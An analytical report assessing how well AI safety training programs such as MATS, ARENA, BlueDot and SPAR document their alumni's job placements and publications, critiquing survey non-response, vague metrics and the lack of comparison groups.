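MATS reported placements most openly for the extension that followed its winter 2023–24 program. It surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 scholars about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety work and three (17%) were unemployed. The share of all 36 working full-time on safety could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on what the other 18 were doing.

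Few of them had found jobs at established organizations. Six were doing independent research and four were in doctoral programs. MATS reports in its summary that 6% (one person) were at technical safety organizations, but in the main text that about 17% (three people) had found work at established organizations. Both figures could be true if two of the three were at other kinds of organization. One person who joined a frontier lab was not working on safety there.

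In an earlier survey, almost all of the 16 respondents said that near the end of the extension they had hoped to join an existing safety organization. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and did so. In the 2025 survey, however, all four respondents from the same extension appear to be at frontier labs. Those four may have moved since the earlier survey, and people with good news may have been more willing to answer, but the difference is another reason to doubt that column.

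MATS called the unemployment a partial failure in preparing scholars to leave the program. It counted any paid position as employment, including academic work and other training programs, so these three people had no paid work of any kind. MATS attributed such cases to a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in skills or experience. It planned more career coaching and wanted to identify at-risk scholars earlier, including those who would face visa problems.

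The publication figures from this follow-up are ambiguous. About 75% of scholars had published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. According to the summary, conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be 43% of all scholars, but the main text gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort that had published a peer-reviewed paper.

### Surveys and claims from other programs

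ARENA avoids most of the non-response problem by surveying participants on the last day of its boot camp, when they are all still there, but hardly anyone has had time to find a job by then. The table combines ARENA's reports on four rounds.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed full-time AI safety work | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | 24 applying or planning to |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | 23 applying or planning to |
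| 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 0 | 4 in hiring processes, 24 applying or planning to, 1 in part-time safety work |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 in hiring processes, 13 applying or planning to, 1 heading for a neighbouring field |

The first column of results counts jobs and offers whether or not ARENA led to them. ARENA notes that all six people with jobs in 8.0 had confirmed them before the course began. For 6.0, ARENA counted offers to start or continue full-time safety work, and one of the four people with an offer was still applying elsewhere. ARENA reported no confirmed jobs in 7.0, although participants enjoyed that round more than any other. The clearest sign of an effect is that two participants in 8.0 and one in 7.0 had entered a hiring process as a direct result of attending.

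A stated plan to apply is also a much weaker outcome than working in the field. ARENA reported that 24 of 33 participants in 4.0 were applying or planning to apply, and a follow-up a year later could have shown how many succeeded. Adding the first two columns for that round would give 28 of 33, or 85%, which looks similar to MATS's 80% but mostly counts people who were still applying or planning to apply.

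LASR Labs runs a program in London in which teams of three or four write a research paper with a supervisor. It reported in its call for summer 2026 that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had "gone on to work in AI safety/security", and repeated the figure in its call for winter 2027. That wording could include someone who worked in the field for six months and then left, whereas MATS's 80% refers to what alumni do now. LASR's figure could therefore be higher than MATS's even if the same share of both programs' alumni were still in the field.

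Other programs name employers without giving a placement rate. Pivotal reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts and lists places where some of them have worked, including Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's fellowship, which is itself a temporary training program. ERA lists the organizations of 27 alumni out of more than 200 fellows, but it chose them as examples, so the list doesn't show how many fellows found such jobs. The list also seems to be out of date, since it gives one alumna's employer as GovAI while a profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

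SPAR's claim is vaguer still. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) write in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* that earlier projects "led to full-time job offers for mentees". Two offers would make this true, and SPAR had more than 90 projects in that round alone.

### Time since the program and the job market

In MATS's 2025 survey, 56 of the 73 respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 7.1 (77%) had published something since the program, compared with 12 of the 33 from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1 (36%). Most research papers take longer to write and publish than the newer fellows had had, so their lower rate does not necessarily mean they were less productive.

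Employment figures also depend on when alumni are asked, since they can rise as people find jobs and fall as people leave the field. ARENA asks on the last day, MATS asked its extension scholars after five months, and respondents to the 2024 survey had finished anywhere from several months to more than two years earlier. MATS limited its 80% figure to people who graduated before 2025, which gave everyone at least nine months to find work but excluded those who entered the job market most recently.

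The AI safety job market appears to have been difficult for junior researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. They said organizations have too few senior people who can supervise others, so they hire only people who need little supervision, even when money is available. When judging candidates, the interviewees relied most on having worked with them or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. Several expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it.

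MATS describes this as a summary of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It does not count vacancies, and when a reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on hiring had come true, MATS had not formally checked. The interviews still make it plausible that someone who finished in 2026 would need longer to find a job than an equally good researcher who finished in 2023. They also suggest that a well-known fellowship could become more valuable when hiring is tight, because a mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months can give the kind of recommendation employers want.

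A weak job market may not show up in the programs' figures. Pivotal accepted about 90% of applicants for extensions in its last cohort, and MATS admits more than 80% of its fellows to an extension. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 public profiles, over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. Someone who moves from one funded research position to the next counts as working on AI safety under most of these definitions, even if no organization has hired them. Separate figures for permanent jobs, temporary fellowships and independent research would show whether more people are doing this.

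Comparing cohorts at the same interval, such as 12 months after the program, would remove the advantage earlier alumni have, but it would not separate the effect of the job market from that of changes in who gets in. MATS has become much more selective since summer 2022, so later fellows may be stronger candidates looking for work in a harder market. If the same share of earlier and later fellows had jobs after a year, the program's effect could have stayed the same, or better selection could have made up for fewer openings.

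## What public profiles show about alumni

Alumni who ignore a survey often still have a LinkedIn profile or a personal website. Program staff or an outsider can look up each person on the list of attendees and record what they seem to be doing. This greatly reduces non-response, but the researcher has to decide what counts as AI safety work. An engineer may list Anthropic as their employer without saying whether the job involves safety. People who have changed jobs may not have updated their pages, and independent researchers may have no employer to list.

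Some alumni don't turn up in a search. Counting them as outside the field gives a low estimate of the share who work in AI safety, while leaving them out probably gives a high one, because people who work in the field tend to leave more public traces of it.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

In May 2024 BlueDot Impact published a study of the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. Staff reviewed their applications, which included a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans, and judged that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. Staff then searched online for signs that each person was doing "AI safety-motivated work" and sent out a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were now working roughly full-time on AI safety.

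That is 36% of 342, though BlueDot gives 37%, which would fit a total of about 330. Staff may have left a few people out of the calculation.

BlueDot counts 105 newcomers to AI safety by subtracting the 18 people who started in the field from the 123 who were in it two years later. This assumes that all 18 were still there. If three had left, there would be 108 newcomers. Either way, about a third of the 324 people who started outside the field had entered it by then.

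The study doesn't report how many people staff couldn't find, how many answered the survey or what staff did when a profile was unclear. The "AI safety-motivated" label depends on someone's reasons as well as their job, so two people doing the same work could be classified differently. BlueDot also calls the 123 people "graduates", although it didn't know who had finished.

### Redirected or accelerated

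BlueDot divided the 105 newcomers by what they wrote in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they had other plans or none at all. Staff compared those plans with what the 20 did later and with their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. BlueDot's conclusion, however, credits the course with all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot believes the course helped them find roles sooner and do better in them.

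If the course redirected exactly 20 people, the other 103 would have been working in AI safety by 2024 anyway. That is 30% of everyone offered a place, which is high for a group that started at 5%, but it may be right. ChatGPT drew a great deal of attention to AI after its release in November 2022, and the number of safety jobs grew. Anyone who applies to a course on AI alignment is also already curious about the subject, even if they have made no career plans.

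BlueDot could have tested this by looking up the 108 people it turned down in 2022. If 30% of them had also entered the field, the course probably had only a small effect on how many people entered it, since the rejected applicants were presumably somewhat weaker. If only 5% had, the course might have done far more than BlueDot claimed, or staff might have been good at picking people who would succeed without it. Looking everyone up again a few years later would help to separate redirection from acceleration, because rejected applicants should catch up if the course only sped alumni up.

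Without that comparison, the split depends heavily on a few lines in an application form. Someone with no plans in January 2022 might have made some by June even without the course. Some of the 85 might have given up on their tentative plans without it, so 20 is not a maximum. BlueDot also doesn't say how many of the 342 began with no interest in an AI safety career. The 20 who changed direction would be half of that group if it had 40 people, but only a tenth if it had 200.

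The course cost about £440 a person, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is £7,500 for each person redirected if BlueDot is right about all 20, and about £14,000 if "most" means 11.

Holton and Yagudin made a similar estimate in their January 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp for Arb Research. Of the 101 participants they followed, 21 had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (8%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

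In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all 249 participants if no non-respondent would have said the same. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. BlueDot's 20 people are 6% of those offered places, which is in the same range, but this agreement only weakly supports either estimate because neither study had a comparison group. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that people who seemed to change direction after the camp might have done so without it. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp.

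### What BlueDot has claimed since

BlueDot Impact says 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Its *Startup studio* comes closest to a definition when it mentions placing people in "impactful jobs at AI companies, governments and non-profits". This lists types of employer but not types of work, so the roles could include biosecurity.

BlueDot Impact makes a vaguer claim on its technical course page, that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. If that means between 200 and 999 people, it is 2–10% of everyone trained. In a profile on a jobs site, BlueDot Impact says "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. That count covers only three employers, but it could include graduates who don't work on safety.

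The 25% can't apply to all 10,000 people if an impactful role means full-time AI safety work, because that would be 2,500 people and *Startup studio* puts the whole field at about 2,000. In October 2026 BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, told an interviewer that two to three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well. The 25% and the "100s" could both be right if BlueDot tracked fewer people. For example, 25% of 3,000 graduates would be 750.

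BlueDot Impact's published totals leave the number of graduates unclear. Its *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, which add up to 1,300, but the organization counted 2,000 graduates in its report on 2023.

A fall from 36% to 25%, or even to 5%, wouldn't necessarily mean that the courses had become worse. The 36% figure describes people about two years after they joined a course, while the 25% figure is for placements within six months. BlueDot also relied on word of mouth until 2023, so its early participants tended to know people in the field already. Advertising brings in people with weaker ties to the field. Suppose 340 early participants had a placement rate of 36% and BlueDot then added 3,000 people with a rate of 5%. The overall rate would fall to about 8%, but the number of people placed would more than double, from about 120 to about 270. Placements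 also depend on the number of openings, and a field of two or three thousand people can't quickly absorb a quarter of a very large intake.

BlueDot could show the trend by repeating its 2022 study on a later course, with the same definition and the same two-year wait.

In 2026 Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported finding about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each match and applied a fairly strict standard for which employers counted. Kairos calls the figure conservative, and an automated search probably does miss people. But Kairos doesn't say how many names it searched for, and SPAR alone expected to accept over 500 people in its next round.

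### Movement between fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programs who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. The programs are MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal; Talos and IAPS, which specialize in AI policy; Tarbell, which trains journalists; and the research programs Apart and PIBBSS.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
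|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All profiles | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

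The last two percentages in the bottom row add up to more than 21.5% because about 13 people did other fellowships both before and after.

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have come from another fellowship as to go on to one, while the reverse was true at ERA. Clay describes ERA as a possible feeder for other programs. Afterwards, 17 of 84 ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 MATS fellows, a difference too large to put down to chance. The difference in how many had already done another fellowship could easily be chance. MATS also admits most of its fellows to its own extension, so some who might otherwise have needed a second fellowship stay at MATS.

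On the technical side, MATS's links with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7) were the most common. GovAI had the same numbers of links with ERA, IAPS and Talos. GovAI has about half as many profiles as MATS, so these links involve a larger share of its fellows. The counts include moves in both directions.

Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. One reader compared these fellows to students who do several internships before graduating. Which view is right depends on whether they learn something new in the second fellowship or mainly use it for income while they look for work, and LinkedIn profiles don't show that.

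The true figures are probably higher. Some of the 647 had little time to start another fellowship because they were still in one or had just finished. Clay also suspects that people leave less competitive programs off their profiles. The data also have gaps for small programs. Clay lists nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but the table includes only four IAPS fellows who did any other fellowship, so at least five people with IAPS experience must be missing from the IAPS row.

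By Clay's preliminary estimate, about 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay separately estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 fellows, worked at frontier AI companies but not on safety teams. Some of them may work in policy, security or operations rather than on making AI more powerful.

Clay warned that both estimates were made quickly. AI tools extracted some of the data, and Clay decided case by case who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. The results depend even more on which alumni had a usable profile, and Clay estimated that only a third to a half did. If half did, between 40% and 90% of all alumni could be in the field. Clay's figure is close to MATS's own 80%, but both could be too high for similar reasons, since people who left for other careers have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship.

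### Publications

Published papers are easier to verify than jobs. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of papers by fellows from cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. The table below combines each cohort with its extension.

| Cohorts | Fellows tracked | Published at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.1 | 51 | 33 (65%) |
| 6.0 and 6.1 | 75 | 57 (76%) |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 73 | 56 (77%) |
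| 8.0 and 8.1 | 96 | 57 (59%) |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) |
| Total | 382 | 215 (56%) |

MATS says the tracker has 584 entries, 202 more than the table. The table lists each person under their latest cohort only, so the extra 202 may be second entries for people who stayed for an extension. The tracker's coverage is far better than the alumni survey's. It includes 96 fellows from the 8.0 round and its extension, only 33 of whom appear in the 2025 survey results.

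The figure for 9.0 is low mostly because those fellows finished recently. Fellows whose latest cohort was an extension were more likely to have published than those who did only the main program (94% versus 62% in the 6.0 round, and 63% versus 48% in the 8.0 round). Extension fellows had more time and support, but MATS may also have given extensions to fellows who already had promising results.

MATS then tested whether applications could predict who would publish, using much the same features as in its study of mentors' evaluations. The AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MATS calls this a moderate signal but warns that it built and tested each model on the same few fellows.

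Overfitting could account for the whole result. The models for 6.0 and 7.0 had five features, and a model with that many can always fit some accidental pattern in a small group. For the 42 fellows in 6.0, five random numbers would be expected to explain about 5/41, or 12%, of the variation in who published. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, and MATS reports 0.72. For the 26 fellows in 7.0, the same calculation gives about 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 that MATS found. The models for 8.0 and 9.0 had even more features. MATS would need to test its models on fellows it hadn't used to build them before it could claim any predictive power.

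The models also leave out everyone who continued into an extension, including 75 of the 96 fellows from the 8.0 round.

In MATS 8.0 and 9.0, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other feature. People who had published before might well have published again without MATS, so a high publication rate may partly show that MATS chose people who were already productive.

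### Following applicants who narrowly missed a place

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist, audited the material published by 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began.

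Thomas-Walters points out that in MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated may be the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But they answered after they knew what the program had done for them, and being willing to work unpaid doesn't guarantee finding a mentor.

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. If a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more, someone with 71 is probably very similar to someone with 69, and a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the program caused it. Researchers would look up both groups 18 months after the decision and record who was working full-time on AI safety. When some people below the cutoff get in and some above it don't, the estimate is:

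Effect of the program = jump in the share working in AI safety ÷ jump in the share admitted

For example, suppose that the program admitted 80% of people just above the cutoff and 10% of those just below it, and that 55% of the first group and 45% of the second later work in AI safety. Dividing the 10-point difference in the share working in AI safety by the 70-point difference in admission rates gives an estimated effect of about 14 percentage points.

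Comparing applicants just above and below MATS's composite score cutoff would be a poor way to estimate the fellowship's effect on employment. MATS let some applicants past the cutoff by other routes, and most people who reached the streams still didn't get an offer. If passing the cutoff raised a borderline applicant's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and the fellowship raised the chance of a later safety job by 30 points, employment in safety would rise by only 3 points at the cutoff.

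The waitlist would be more useful. The 63 people on it had all satisfied at least one stream, and some missed out partly because a mentor had run out of places. MATS could compare them with a similar number who had received offers from the same streams but ranked near the bottom of their lists. With 63 people in each group, and about half of them ending up in AI safety, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 25 percentage points. With four rounds of that size, the minimum would fall to about 12 points. Most other programs are smaller, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data across them. Programs would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

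A near-miss study measures a program's effect on borderline applicants. Program staff often care more about a few outstanding people, who would get in under any cutoff and have no close match among rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without a program. That is plausible for entering the field, but less so for starting a new organization.

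Applicants whom MATS rejects or waitlists may join Astra or get into MATS the following year, so comparing them with MATS fellows would measure how much MATS adds beyond their other options. Such comparisons could show almost no effect for each fellowship separately, even if removing all the fellowships would greatly shrink the field.

In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the program's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, whether or not they would have got there eventually. The same design could test whether MATS does this by measuring how long each group takes to find a first job in the field. Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round, which would give much stronger evidence. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that even slightly weaker choices could matter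 a lot if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Neither objection applies to looking up applicants MATS has already rejected.

Even a well-run study of applicants would not measure the effect on employers. If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the program has changed who works in the field without making the field larger. Thomas-Walters found no program that had published evidence on this. One way to get such evidence would be to ask hiring managers whom they would have hired instead.

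The closest attempt Thomas-Walters found in the effective altruism community is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes over time in people who attended community conferences with changes in people who didn't. ML4Good has said it will aim to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants that could make it easier to pool results from several programs.
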